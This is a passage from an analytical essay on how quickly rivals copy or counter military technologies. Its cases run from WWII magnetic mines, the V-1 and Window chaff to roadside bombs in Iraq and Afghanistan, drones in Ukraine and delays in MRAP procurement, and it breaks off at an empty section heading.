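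Gilli and Gilli argue that copying is easy only if the copier has, or can quickly acquire, the industry to turn a foreign design into a working weapon, and can also obtain the knowledge behind the design. Much of that knowledge is now tacit, held in the experience of engineers and the routines of their companies, so a spy who steals the blueprints does not get it. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a modern jet engine. They compare Imperial Germany, which soon matched Britain's revolutionary battleship Dreadnought, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive cyber espionage.

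Two cases are again thin evidence, and the atomic bomb does not fit easily as a third. It was among the most demanding industrial projects of its time, yet the Soviet Union copied it in four years. Still, the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin's government told them to ignore the cost, so it met the first condition. The J-20 is harder to judge. Days before its first public flight, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that China might be further ahead than American intelligence had predicted. But the J-20 may not perform like an F-22 just because it resembles one. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli stress that China also lagged in engines and aerospace software.

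Robert Farley, a critic of their article, accepts that its argument holds for the most advanced systems. But he points out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that much of the military technology that spreads is simpler, such as cruise missiles. This seems the right limit on the claim. Brow adds that attackers in cyberspace need far less money and industry than makers of physical weapons, which is a reason for caution in applying the fighter-jet argument to the American lead over China in AI.

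Cost and organisation can be obstacles as well as complexity. Michael Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory", which Brow uses throughout, holds that a military innovation spreads according to how much money it takes and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons need a great deal of money but little reorganisation, since a government can keep them outside its normal military command. Germany had the money and equipment for radar but lacked the organisation. When a weapon is very expensive to copy, a rival may look for another way to restore the balance, such as developing countermeasures.

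### Two centuries of adoption lags

A much larger set of cases comes from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflicts between states. In *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) used about 500 sources to record when countries adopted 29 arms technologies, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, between 1816 and 2023. The data cover nearly all states with at least half a million people. A country counts as adopting a technology in the first year its military or another branch of government uses it, not counting prototypes. Its adoption lag is the number of years between the first adoption anywhere and its own. France was the first to adopt artillery with an effective recoil mechanism, in 1898, and Germany followed in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years.

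The leading countries, those of Western Europe plus Russia and the United States, had average lags of five to ten years. These averages are only a rough guide to how long a lead lasts, because they include weapons a country introduced itself, which have a lag of zero. Hariri and Wingender also assigned a lag of 50 years to any technology a country had not adopted by 2023. They left out fifth-generation stealth fighters because these are still spreading.

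Countries adopted technologies faster under threat. A country adopted a technology about 2.5 years sooner than its own usual pace if it was at war within ten years of the technology's introduction, and about 3.2 years sooner if a neighbour adopted it in that period. These are correlations, but they fit the radar case, in which Germany reorganised once bombers threatened it.

Part of any lag is time when rivals aren't trying to catch up. Prussia issued breech-loading rifles to its soldiers in 1848, but for about sixteen years only a few of its allies followed, because other armies weren't convinced. Then Prussia used the rifles to beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. Horowitz calls such an event a "demonstration point". By 1870, six years after the first of these wars, only a few states were without breech-loaders.

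A leader can also stay ahead while rivals copy everything it makes. The second generation of jet fighters appeared in 1954, the third in 1960, the fourth in 1972 and the fifth in 2005. A country that was always ten years behind would have received its second-generation fighters in 1964, four years after the third generation appeared. But it would have had fourth-generation fighters by 1982, and would not have faced a newer generation for another 23 years.

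### Copying a weapon does not stop it

Hariri and Wingender excluded radar, warships, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and missile defences, partly because they wanted to study how governments repress their own people. Their data therefore show how long countries took to acquire the same weapon as the leader, not how long they took to find a countermeasure, and these times can differ greatly.

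Defending against a weapon can require different capabilities from building it. The Soviet bomb of 1949 helped to deter an attack, but it could not stop an American bomber. Serbia shot down a stealth aircraft although it had never built one.

Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022 and could not have built an equivalent of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in time to be useful, so it built uncrewed attack boats instead. Tollast and Watling acknowledge that a well-run warship with working sensors could defeat these boats, but Russia had to keep its ships at sea to maintain a blockade, which exposed them for long periods. Ukraine could also threaten Russian merchant ships in return. Tollast and Watling recommend that countries that can't match an enemy's technology make similarly narrow investments, aimed at how the enemy uses its advantage.

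Gilli and Gilli also distinguish between countering a rival's weapons and copying them. They argue that a countermeasure can only cancel a rival's gains, and that a state that wants to project power across oceans must eventually have its own carriers, submarines and fighters. Their evidence that copying has become harder therefore bears on who can become a great power, and much less on how long a defender stays exposed. China has pursued both aims, but when Brow wrote in 2017 it was putting more effort into keeping American forces away than into building its own stealth aircraft.

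## Countermeasures in wartime and the attacker's next move

Copying a rival's weapon usually takes years, but defenders under attack have sometimes found a countermeasure within months. Britain did so against the magnetic mine in 1939–40 and against the V-1 flying bomb in 1944. In longer contests, such as with roadside bombs in Afghanistan and drones in Ukraine, attackers have had time to adapt, and many of the defenders' gains have been temporary.

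### The magnetic mine

The Royal Navy suspected in the first week of the war that Germany was using mines that exploded without contact. It was sure by 16 September 1939, when an underwater explosion damaged the steamer City of Paris without piercing the hull. But a mine can respond to magnetism in many ways, and a sweep that explodes one type may not explode another, so the Navy needed to know the German mine's "firing rule", the exact magnetic change that set it off.

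The British recovered a German magnetic mine from the Shoeburyness mudflats in late November. After the naval officer John Ouvry disarmed it, the physicist Albert Wood and two assistants took its fuze apart, according to the Australian War Memorial. British magnetic mines reacted to how quickly the horizontal part of the magnetic field changed. *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters* explains that the German mine reacted to a change in the vertical part, and only in the direction that a ship built in the northern hemisphere would cause. The steel of such a ship picks up magnetism from the Earth, with its north pole pointing down.

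This knowledge led to two countermeasures. "Degaussing" reduced the magnetism of the ships. Workers ran electric cable around the hull, and the current in it produced a field that opposed the ship's own. The ship then disturbed the magnetic field around a mine much less, often too little to set it off. A cheaper method, "wiping", used a cable to alter the magnetism of the steel temporarily, so the ship did not have to carry a coil. The other countermeasure, the "LL sweep", was a long floating cable that a trawler towed. Pulses of current through the cable exploded mines at a distance.

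Degaussing did not make ships immune, and it left the mines in place. It also took about as much work as arming the whole merchant fleet. The Navy had prepared before the war to arm merchant ships, but it had to build a degaussing organisation from nothing. The science was further along, since research on the magnetism of ships had sped up after 1935. That research laid the groundwork for degaussing, according to The Engineer's *November 1945 how Britain went on the offensive with magnetic mines*.

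The first four LL trawlers started work on 28 March 1940, 18 weeks after the recovery of the mine and almost seven months after the first suspicious sinkings. They quickly exploded four mines in the Thames estuary, but the blasts damaged the trawlers so badly that the Navy ordered stronger construction for the seventy others then fitting out.

Mines of all types sank 27 merchant ships in November, 33 in December, 21 in January, 15 in February, 14 in March and 11 in April. Most of the fall came before the LL trawlers had done anything. Degaussing probably explains some of it, but Germany was also running short of magnetic mines by December, and the totals include ships that struck ordinary contact mines.

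### The V-1 and the move to the coast

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead. Germany launched it at London from ramps in northern France. Britain had plenty of warning. In December 1943 Allied bombers began attacking the launching sites, and Air Marshal Roderick Hill, the commander of Britain's air defences, started planning for any V-1s that got through. Duncan Sandys, who chaired the government's committee on the threat, later said that the bombardment would almost certainly have started in early 1944 without these attacks. *Defence of London* (Otago Daily Times, 1944) reports that Sandys also said German firing units had been waiting on the French coast in January. Under the exposed-period rule, the bombing gained time for Britain by lengthening Germany's exploitation time.

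The first flying bombs arrived on 13 June 1944, and the main attack began two days later. The figures below come from *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the official history of Britain's air defence. The percentages are shares of the bombs that the defences observed.

| Period | Bombs observed | Destroyed | By fighters | By guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 42% | 32% | 9% |
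| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 59% | 22% | 32% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 638 | 63% | 11% | 52% |
| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 125 | 73% | 3% | 70% |
| Whole campaign | 7,488 | 53% | 25% | 25% |

Balloons trailing steel cables brought down most of the rest. Over the whole campaign the defences destroyed 3,957 bombs, but 2,419 still reached London. (Germany launched about 10,500, so nearly 3,000 crashed or went astray before the defences observed them.)

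The guns did badly at first. They stood on the North Downs, a line of hills south of London. Their radars sat in hollows for protection from German jamming, but echoes from the surrounding ground interfered with them there. The bombs usually flew at two or three thousand feet, which was too high for the light guns but so low that they crossed the heavy guns' field of fire before the crews could aim by hand. Gunners also had to hold their fire when a fighter chased a bomb into their area. *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (Hill, 1948) described a growing mistrust between pilots and gunners.

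The fighters did better, but they had only about five minutes between the coast and the guns to catch a bomb almost as fast as they were. Mechanics stripped off armour and paint, polished the surfaces and adjusted the engines to take special fuel, which added as much as 30 miles per hour. Pilots learned to fly ahead on the same course and fire as the bomb drew level. Some tipped bombs over with a wing. By early July Hill thought these improvements had nearly reached their limit.

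On 13 July one of Hill's staff officers, Air Commodore Ambler, proposed moving all the guns to the coast. Ambler had been told only to write an explanation of some new rules for pilots, but had decided that the rules did not go far enough. Hill agreed the same afternoon. He did not ask his superiors, because crews were already fixing guns into permanent positions on the Downs and he expected that it would be too late to move them by the time a consultation finished. The move involved 23,000 men and women, and all the heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July. The Air Staff then told Hill that he should have asked and that he would be responsible for the outcome.

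The new position gave the gunners a clear view over the sea and reduced the ground echoes on their radars. Pilots now had to stay out of the gunners' area, so the gunners could fire freely and train whenever no bombs were coming. Most of the bombs they hit fell into the water. The move was possible because Allied bombing had wrecked the German jamming stations before the Normandy landings, so the guns no longer had to be hidden in the hills.

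Better radar fire control dealt with the problem of aiming. The American SCR-584 radar could follow a target automatically and pass its position to a predictor, a machine that calculated where to point the gun so that the shell would meet the bomb. Hill had been waiting for this equipment since February. It began to arrive in late June, but crews needed intensive training before they could use much of it.

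The proximity fuze removed the need to time the explosion in advance. An ordinary anti-aircraft shell burst after a delay that the crew had set before firing. A shell moving at 500 metres per second travels 50 metres in a tenth of a second, so a very small timing error was enough to waste it. The new fuze contained a tiny radio that set off the shell when it came near the target. Hill could not allow these fuzes inland, where they endangered people and buildings, so the guns had to move before their crews could use the new fuzes.

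These changes overlapped, so the campaign totals don't show how much each one helped. At first, the move alone was not enough. In the first six days on the coast, 204 of 473 bombs (43%) reached London, compared with 34% in the week of 6 to 13 July, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the same official history, though good weather and a lighter attack had helped the defences that week. The guns improved immediately after the move, but it had cut the fighters' area in two, and the fighters lost more than the guns gained. The large improvement came over the next few weeks, as crews trained and used the new equipment. On 28 August the defences destroyed 90 of 97 bombs, 65 of them with guns, and four reached London.

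The defences took about ten and a half weeks from the start of the main attack to reach that point. Allied armies captured the launching areas a few days later, so the best results came when the main attack was almost over. The bombs had already killed about 3,000 people by the middle of July.

### What made the answers fast

The captured mine saved months of guesswork, but Britain also had a sweep under development and years of research to draw on. A specimen would have been much less useful to a country starting from nothing. The V-1 defence relied even more on existing work. By the summer of 1944, radar fire control and the proximity fuze had already been developed for use against ordinary aircraft.

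Not all preparation would have helped. Before the war, the Admiralty wanted to build a "mine destructor ship" with a huge magnet in its bows to explode mines ahead of it, but the ship was left out of the 1939 budget as "unwarranted expenditure". When Britain built such ships during the war, they were very vulnerable to the mines they exploded, so the earlier decision probably did little harm.

Defenders relied on changes in tactics until the equipment was ready. Pilots could adopt new ways of attacking V-1s within days, and moving the guns took less than four days. These changes required people with the authority to make them, and Hill's decision to move the guns might have taken much longer if he had followed the usual procedure.

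A defender can sometimes do all of this before the attack. In 2008 a US Army unit, the Asymmetric Warfare Group, fitted small commercial drones with dummy munitions for an exercise, and the defending troops could not stop them. The group published a guide to recognising drones in 2011 and later experimented with the same off-the-shelf models that the Islamic State was using. By the end of 2015 almost all American soldiers going to Iraq had learned to recognise drones, and most had some training in defeating them. *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020) dates the first casualties from the Islamic State's drones to late 2016. By the time of the article, the drones had killed or wounded more than 100 Iraqi soldiers but had not directly killed any Americans.

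In terms of the exposed-period rule, the American countermeasure was ready before the rival could use its weapon at scale. Two of the article's three writers had worked on these problems for the group, and the third was writing its history, so they may overstate the group's share of the success. The drones were also fragile, flew badly in poor weather and were easy to jam. Still, the Iraqi losses suggest that an unprepared army would have fared worse.

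### Window: holding back a measure that works

A side may also have a countermeasure ready and decide not to use it. By 1942 Britain had developed "Window", its own version of chaff, which bombers could drop as strips of metal foil. A strip reflects radio waves most strongly when

strip length ≈ radar wavelength ÷ 2

The German Würzburg radars, which directed guns and fighters, used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so foil strips about 27 centimetres long worked well against them. But anyone who found a strip in a field could work out the idea and copy it. British commanders feared that German bombers would use foil against Britain's radars, so they held Window back for more than a year, just as Germany had shelved its own chaff.

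Britain finally used Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943 and lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. Germany soon found ways around it. Fighter pilots relied less on directions from the ground and looked for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights. The following winter, German night fighters received a new radar, the SN-2, with a wavelength of more than three metres. Window's short strips had little effect on it, because the best strip against that radar would have been over one and a half metres long. On 30 March 1944 Britain lost 95 of about 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg, though moonlight also helped the German pilots.

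The British were right that Germany would copy them. German bombers dropped foil over England before the end of 1943, but their offensive early the next year still failed. Hill called it "extraordinarily ineffective". By then Germany had fewer bombers and Britain had better radars. Foil might have done Britain much more harm in 1942, so Britain's delay in using it was not obviously foolish at first. The delay looks harder to justify by early 1943, when British bombers were crossing Germany in large numbers and few German bombers were coming the other way.

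### The next mine

Germany also changed its mines once Britain had learned to sweep them. In the spring of 1940, British sweeps stopped working on some new minefields because Germany had reversed the magnetic polarity of some mines and put delay devices in others. *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020) explains that sweepers then had to cover the same water twice, once for each polarity. In August the Navy confirmed that some mines also had "ship counts", which let several ships pass before the mine exploded.

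Simple changes to mines multiplied the sweepers' work. If a mine explodes only under the sixth ship, a sweeper has to pass over it six times. If it could also be set to either magnetic polarity, clearing the channel may take twelve passes instead of one. The sweep still works, but a fleet of the same size can keep much less water open.

In October 1940 Germany introduced a mine that responded to sound. The Royal Navy noticed that minelaying aircraft were switching off their engines as they dropped these mines, and that faster ships were setting them off. It advised ships in shallow water to keep below nine knots, which protected them from the mines but made them easier targets for aircraft and submarines. Later that month Britain recovered one of the mines on the Welsh coast. By the end of the year the Navy was widely fitting ships with a vibrating hammer that could set off the mines with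 its noise.

That took two or three months, compared with almost seven for the magnetic mine. By then Britain had skilled minesweeping crews and experts who knew how to take a new mine apart. A defender can therefore respond faster each time, even though no single countermeasure lasts.

### Roadside bombs in Afghanistan

The mines and flying bombs are well-documented successes, which makes them a poor guide to how often countermeasures work. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) draws on a much larger body of evidence, declassified US military records of 94,679 incidents involving homemade bombs in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. Insurgents detonated 36,681 of these bombs, troops found and cleared 43,420, and the other 14,578 incidents were discoveries of hidden stores of bombs or bomb materials. During this period the United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on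 research and development against such bombs, besides buying new vehicles.

Planted bombs did not become less likely to explode, nor explosions less likely to hurt anyone, as they should have if that money had steadily reduced the threat. In one statistical model, the chance of detonation rose slightly, from 37% in 2006 to 40% in 2014, while another showed no significant trend. About 30% of explosions that hit coalition forces caused casualties, and this rate did not change significantly. The 2020 version of the study again found no decline in detonation or casualty rates.

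The overall casualty rate rose, mainly because the targets changed. Afghan forces took over more of the fighting, and many of them travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. When a bomb exploded under an Afghan army unit without coalition support, it caused casualties around 75% of the time.

Trebbi and colleagues explain the flat trend with a model in which each side learns from the other. In simplified notation,

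A(t) = αA(t−1) + γD(t−1) + new insurgent investment

D(t) = αD(t−1) + ρA(t−1) + new government investment

chance that an attack succeeds = A ÷ (A + D)

A is the insurgents' attacking capability, D is the government's defensive capability, and α is the share of each that carries over to the next period. The insurgents' learning rate, γ, is how much capability they gain from each unit of defence they encounter, and ρ is the government's learning rate. Any new defence therefore protects troops now but also gives the insurgents something to study.

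With two periods, the success rate stays constant only if

ρ ÷ γ = (government resources ÷ insurgent resources)²

A government with three times the insurgents' resources would need to learn nine times as fast for the insurgents' success rate to stay level between the two periods. If it learned faster, the rate would rise, because the insurgents would hold back at first to avoid teaching the government too much.

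The model is better at showing how learning can cancel out the effect of spending than at predicting numbers. In its solution, the insurgents' success rate in the final period equals their share of both sides' total resources. By this formula, a government with 99 times the insurgents' resources should hold their success rate to 1%. In Afghanistan the gap in money was huge, yet about 46% of the planted bombs exploded.

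The data also don't include the individual countermeasures, so a flat trend could mean that the equipment was useless or that the insurgents kept up with it. Accounts from the field support the second explanation. Between 2006 and 2007, troops pushed heavy rollers ahead of their vehicles to set off pressure-plate bombs, and the insurgents responded by placing the explosive some distance behind the plate. It then went off under the vehicle when the roller reached the plate. When troops used metal detectors, the insurgents built bombs with little or no metal, and in 2010 the coalition deployed ground-penetrating radar to find those. When an armoured vehicle survived a single mine, the insurgents stacked several together.

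The spending was not necessarily wasted, because casualties would probably have risen if the coalition had stopped adapting while the insurgents continued. The study has no comparison group that went without new equipment, so it cannot be used to estimate the increase.

One district, Panjwai in Kandahar province, did better. The chance that a bomb exploded there fell by about three percentage points a year. Troops combined the technology with foot patrols, development aid and efforts to win over local people. They found more of the bombs before they exploded, but those that did explode were just as dangerous as before.

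### Why Iraq looked different

In Iraq, the number of attacks needed to cause one American casualty rose from five to 20. In *How the IED Won*, Shell (2017), a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, attributes the rise to better protection, including armour and devices that jammed radio-controlled bombs. Shell reports that in Afghanistan the number fell from 14 to 11 through 2010.

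Some of the difference may come from the starting point. Iraq's figure began very low, when many American vehicles had little armour, so basic protection could achieve a lot. The Afghan records in the Trebbi study begin in 2006, when the coalition may already have made some of the easier gains. This later start might also explain why the Trebbi study finds no improvement in troops' ability to find bombs, while Shell finds that the share they found in both countries rose from 40% in the first months of each war to 60% by the end of 2011.

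The two sources also measure different things. The number of attacks per casualty depends on both the chance that a bomb explodes and the harm it does. If Shell's attacks include the bombs that troops found, a rise in the finding rate from 40% to 60% cuts the share that can explode from 60% to 40%. That alone would raise the number of attacks per casualty only from 5 to 7.5, so most of the Iraqi improvement must have come from armour, jamming or a decline in the bombers' skill.

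A bombing campaign probably depends on a fairly small number of experts, and Iraq's insurgents probably lost more of theirs for good than Afghanistan's did. Over 18 months in Iraq, American operations killed or captured 691 people whom the military considered high-value targets, with the help of evidence taken from bombs. In the same period, many Sunni tribesmen began to work with US forces against the insurgents. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the most capable bomb-makers could withdraw to Pakistan. The records compiled by Trebbi and colleagues show that bombs there became less effective each winter, when most full-time fighters left the country.

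Shell attributes the large fall in total attacks in Iraq to gains against the insurgency itself, and much of the later fall in coalition casualties in Afghanistan to the handover to Afghan forces. The handover reduced the danger to foreign troops without making the bombs less effective. In 2012, attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124%.

The improvement in Iraq didn't make the bombs expensive to use either. Shell cites a $265 device that could disable a $525,000 vehicle. At $265 each, the bombs needed to cause one casualty would have cost about $1,300 when it took five attacks and $5,300 when it took 20. An insurgent group could easily afford the increase, though the improvement gave soldiers a much better chance of coming home unhurt.

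### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have industries that can keep producing new versions of their weapons, and some adaptations have been very quick. Much of the contest has involved jamming, in which one side transmits noise that drowns out the radio or satellite signals the other side's weapons need. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming. He estimated that a new weapon was at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. The Washington Post, which had seen Ukrainian assessments, reported a similar fall in Excalibur's hit rate but said it took months, so the speed of the fall is less certain than the fall itself.

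Drone pilots can respond to jamming by changing radio frequencies, but jammers can then switch to the new ones. In 2024 Russian forces began to use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture. These drones have no radio link to jam, so equipment that had protected vehicles for months did nothing against them. However, the spool is heavy, the fibre can snag and its length limits the drone's range. By 2025 both sides were using these drones widely and hanging nets over roads as protection.

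The larger Shahed-type drones, which Russia sends against cities, follow routes programmed in advance. Ukraine shot many of them down with machine guns mounted on trucks. In 2025 Russia increasingly flew them too high for the guns to reach, and Ukraine turned to interceptor drones that could climb after them. What matters for the defender's budget is

cost per interception = price of one interceptor × interceptors launched per drone destroyed

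Ukrainian interceptors have typically cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and a third of them succeed, each interception costs $9,000. At a success rate of one in ten, it costs $30,000. Most estimates of a Shahed's price start at around $20,000, so the defender spends less than the attacker in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Both figures are far below the price of a Patriot missile, though they exclude the cost of radars, crews and training. Russia has also introduced a faster, jet-powered Shahed that many of the existing interceptor quadcopters would struggle to catch.

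The very short adaptation times mostly describe changes to equipment that both sides already had, such as a new frequency or a different jamming signal. New kinds of equipment took much longer. Russia first used Shaheds in Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, but interceptor drones did not become an important part of the defence until 2025. Fibre-optic drones became common only after more than two years of war. An army can therefore adjust its existing equipment every few weeks and still be exposed for years to a weapon that requires a new kind of equipment to counter.

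## Why defensive measures arrive late

A defender who needs a new kind of equipment has to recognise the threat, agree on a requirement, find the money, develop, test and produce the equipment, and train people to use it. Engineers do only some of this work. In the American response to roadside bombs in Iraq, which official inquiries have documented unusually well, recognising the threat and deciding what to buy took up most of the time.

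### Which stages can overlap

If each stage starts only when the one before it has finished, the response time is the sum of the times for all seven stages. Stages that run side by side take as long as the slowest of them. A defender can therefore save years by overlapping stages, without speeding any of them up.

Some stages can't overlap much. Nobody can write a requirement for an unnoticed threat, and a factory can't build a device until engineers have settled most of its design. Other stages follow one another mainly because of rules or habit. American policy normally requires full testing before a weapon reaches its users, but a factory can start production before testing ends if the buyer accepts that weapons it has already bought may need repairs. Training can begin on the first few units, and suppliers can stock up on steel before an order arrives.

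Budgeting can also delay defensive measures. Army research organisations usually plan projects and budgets several years ahead, according to the National Academies, so they are unlikely to have set aside money for a threat that appears this year.

Development can also take longer than necessary because people don't know what their colleagues have already done. Day (2009), in *A Comparison of U.S. Responses to Unexpected Technology Breakthroughs*, gives the example of the M1 Abrams tank. In 1972 the task force planning the tank learned by chance of a much stronger type of armour while visiting Britain to look at guns. American military laboratories had similar technology and had known about it since 1964.

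### Roadside bombs in Iraq

The first recorded attack on the US Army with an improvised bomb in Iraq killed four soldiers on 29 March 2003, according to Day, a US Army colonel. The United States took about six months to recognise these bombs as a strategic threat, one that could affect the outcome of the war. Its first response was a small task force and the Asymmetric Warfare Group, which shared information and worked on tactics. The Pentagon did not create a large dedicated body, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), until February 2006, almost three years after the first attack.

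Soldiers improvised in the meantime. *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010) describes units that rigged up their own jammers and vehicle armour, and troops who asked their families to buy equipment and send it to Iraq.

The delay is easiest to trace in the purchase of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy armoured trucks with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. Marines in an MRAP were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than those in an armoured version of the Humvee, the standard light military vehicle. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) found that the Pentagon knew before the war that mines were the main threat to wheeled vehicles in small wars, that the flat-bottomed Humvee was vulnerable to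 them, and that V-shaped hulls could reduce injuries by as much as 70%. South Africa had developed vehicles with such hulls by the 1980s.

The Marine Corps could also buy them fairly quickly in small numbers. A Marine force requested some for its engineers in December 2003, and the first went into service ten months later. On 17 February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq submitted an urgent request for 1,169 more. The Marine Corps' buying office had seen a draft of the request and already identified nine possible suppliers.

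The request for mine-resistant (MRAP) vehicles stalled at the requirement stage. In June 2005 the commandant of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Marine Humvee in Iraq with the armoured version. Staff stopped processing the MRAP request in August, although the commandant later told the Inspector General's auditors that he had not meant them to. The request never reached the council that could have approved it. Its entry in the tracking system stayed unchanged from March 2005 until an IT specialist closed it in November 2006.

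The decision to buy armoured Humvees had a reasonable basis. Most bombs at the time exploded beside vehicles, a production line for armoured Humvees was already running, and the few MRAP-type vehicles in Iraq had reliability problems. Marine officials later said that no company could have supplied such a heavily armoured fleet quickly. But the general who signed the request had expected the insurgents to find a way to defeat the armoured Humvee. In the summer of 2006, the insurgents began to place more bombs under vehicles, where the armoured Humvee gave too little protection. Commanders in Iraq asked for MRAPs again that year, requesting 185 in May and 1,000 in July.

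Sullivan (2009), in *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, gave Congress the later dates on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. Together with the earlier records, they divide the response as follows:

| Step | Dates | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded attack to the request for 1,169 vehicles | March 2003 to February 2005 | 23 |
| Request to first contract | February 2005 to November 2006 | 21 |
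| First contract to first deliveries | November 2006 to February 2007 | 3 |
| First deliveries to initial operational capability | February 2007 to October 2007 | 8 |

(Initial operational capability usually means that some units have the equipment and can operate and maintain it.) About 44 of the 55 months, or 80%, had passed before anyone signed a contract for these vehicles. During that time, armour kits, jammers and better Humvees gave troops partial protection.

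Once the purchase began, it moved very fast. In May 2007 the secretary of defense, Robert Gates, made MRAPs the Pentagon's most important purchase, and the programme received a rating that gave its contracts priority for materials. The Army relaxed a restriction on foreign armour steel, and the Pentagon paid to expand steel and tyre production. Several manufacturers bought steel and parts at their own risk before they had orders. In February 2007 a single company made ten vehicles. The industry had produced 6,935 by March 2008 and 16,204 by July 2009. Congress provided about $22.7 billion for them, or roughly $1.4 million each.

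Testing ran from March 2007 to June 2008, alongside production. If the Pentagon had waited for the tests to finish before buying in bulk, it would have placed its main orders in the summer of 2008. Because it overlapped the two, it had 9,121 vehicles by May 2008.

The decision in 2005 therefore set the programme back more than any delay in the factories. If the first contract had come three months after the February 2005 request instead of 21, and every later step had taken as long as it did, the first units would have been ready in April 2006, just before the insurgents began putting more bombs under vehicles. That date is probably too optimistic, because the later speed depended on Gates's support and emergency money from Congress, and the programme might have had neither in 2005. But even a slower start would have given the factories longer to expand.

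### Known threats and unforeseen ones

Roadside bombs were not new. T. E. Lawrence used explosives against Turkish trains in the First World War, and British troops faced improvised bombs in Northern Ireland. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, calls a threat of this kind a "known surprise", one of the few that the United States should have seen coming but did not adequately prepare for. In its 2008 study, the board put space, cyber and nuclear threats in this category.

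The board uses the term "surprising surprises" for dangers that someone might have anticipated but that were lost among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. Preparing for all of them would cost too much. The spread of satellite navigation is probably an example. The United States designed GPS to deliver nuclear weapons precisely, but civilian uses grew so quickly that about 90% of the receivers US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War were civilian models. By 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was using GPS in its war with Israel.

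John and Stein conclude that in both categories people had usually imagined the event, and that the main failure lies in deciding which threats to act on and how strongly. Known surprises are common because preparation takes resources now for an uncertain benefit later, and because it may conflict with how members of an armed force see themselves. The Marine Corps staff who reviewed the 2005 request discussed whether MRAPs suited Marines, who pride themselves on moving quickly. The Pentagon also had no regular way to compare neglected threats, so each competed with routine business until it became an emergency.

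A government can also know a weapon well but misjudge how the enemy will use it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders knew that Iraq had Scud missiles and that they were inaccurate, but did not anticipate the political effect of firing them at Israel. Iraq hoped to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition. The Army and the manufacturer of the Patriot missile then designed, tested and fielded two modifications within weeks. Patriot's effectiveness against the Scuds was limited, but it reassured Israelis and helped their government stay out of the war. An upgrade was already under way when the crisis began, and the work could have started much earlier if planners had thought harder about Iraq's options.

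The board's distinction is vulnerable to hindsight. After almost any disaster, an investigator can find someone who predicted it and overlook the many predictions that didn't come true. This objection is weaker in the MRAP case, because commanders made a dated request for a specific vehicle. It is much harder to tell which of today's warnings deserve the same attention.

### How long weapons take to field

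The Pentagon's largest programmes take more than a decade on average to reach initial capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 43 major programmes already in service had taken an average of 132 months from programme start to that point, and another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take an average of 149 months. The average expected time grew from about 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019 to about 12 years for 79 programmes in 2025, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

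The true average is probably worse, because the latest figure leaves out six programmes that are still setting new dates after long delays. Eight others postponed tests or production reviews in the past year without moving their final date, which GAO regards as optimistic.

Urgent purchases are much faster. The following times come from GAO, Sullivan, Day, and John and Stein:

| Route | Time | What it covers |
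|---|---|---|
| Patriot modifications, 1991 | Weeks | Design, testing and fielding |
| Urgent purchases for Iraq and Afghanistan | Average of six months to a year or more | Delivery of mostly existing equipment to troops |
| MRAP | About 33 months | February 2005 request to initial capability |
| "Middle tier" programmes | Up to 5 years, as intended | One round of rapid prototyping or fielding |
| Major programmes in service | 11 years on average | Programme start to initial capability |
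| Major programmes not yet in service | 12.4 years expected | Programme start to initial capability |

These rows aren't directly comparable. An urgent purchase usually involves something a company already sells, while the major programmes include submarines, aircraft carriers and satellites. The starting points also differ. The MRAP took 55 months measured from the first attack, but only eight measured from February 2007, when the Navy approved it for production. The official averages for major programmes are measured from programme start, so they exclude the time taken to notice a threat and agree to respond.

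GAO attributes much of the delay in major programmes to "linear" development. A programme fixes its requirements at the start, works through a sequence of milestones and delivers a finished system years later, by which time the threat may have changed. GAO recommends the "iterative" approach it found at leading companies, in which engineers first build a minimum viable product, the simplest useful version, and then improve it with help from its users. Few of the weapon programmes GAO reviewed do this.

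The Pentagon has tried several times to create faster routes. GAO reported that a 2020 reform gave weapon programmes four routes to choose from, including one for urgent needs. But according to a November 2025 strategy, the department still lacked a fully funded way to deliver linked sets of sensors and weapons within 24 months of a request, even with commercial products. Two years would be much faster than twelve, but it is about as long as it took to award the first contract after the MRAP request.

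### Three attempts at a remedy

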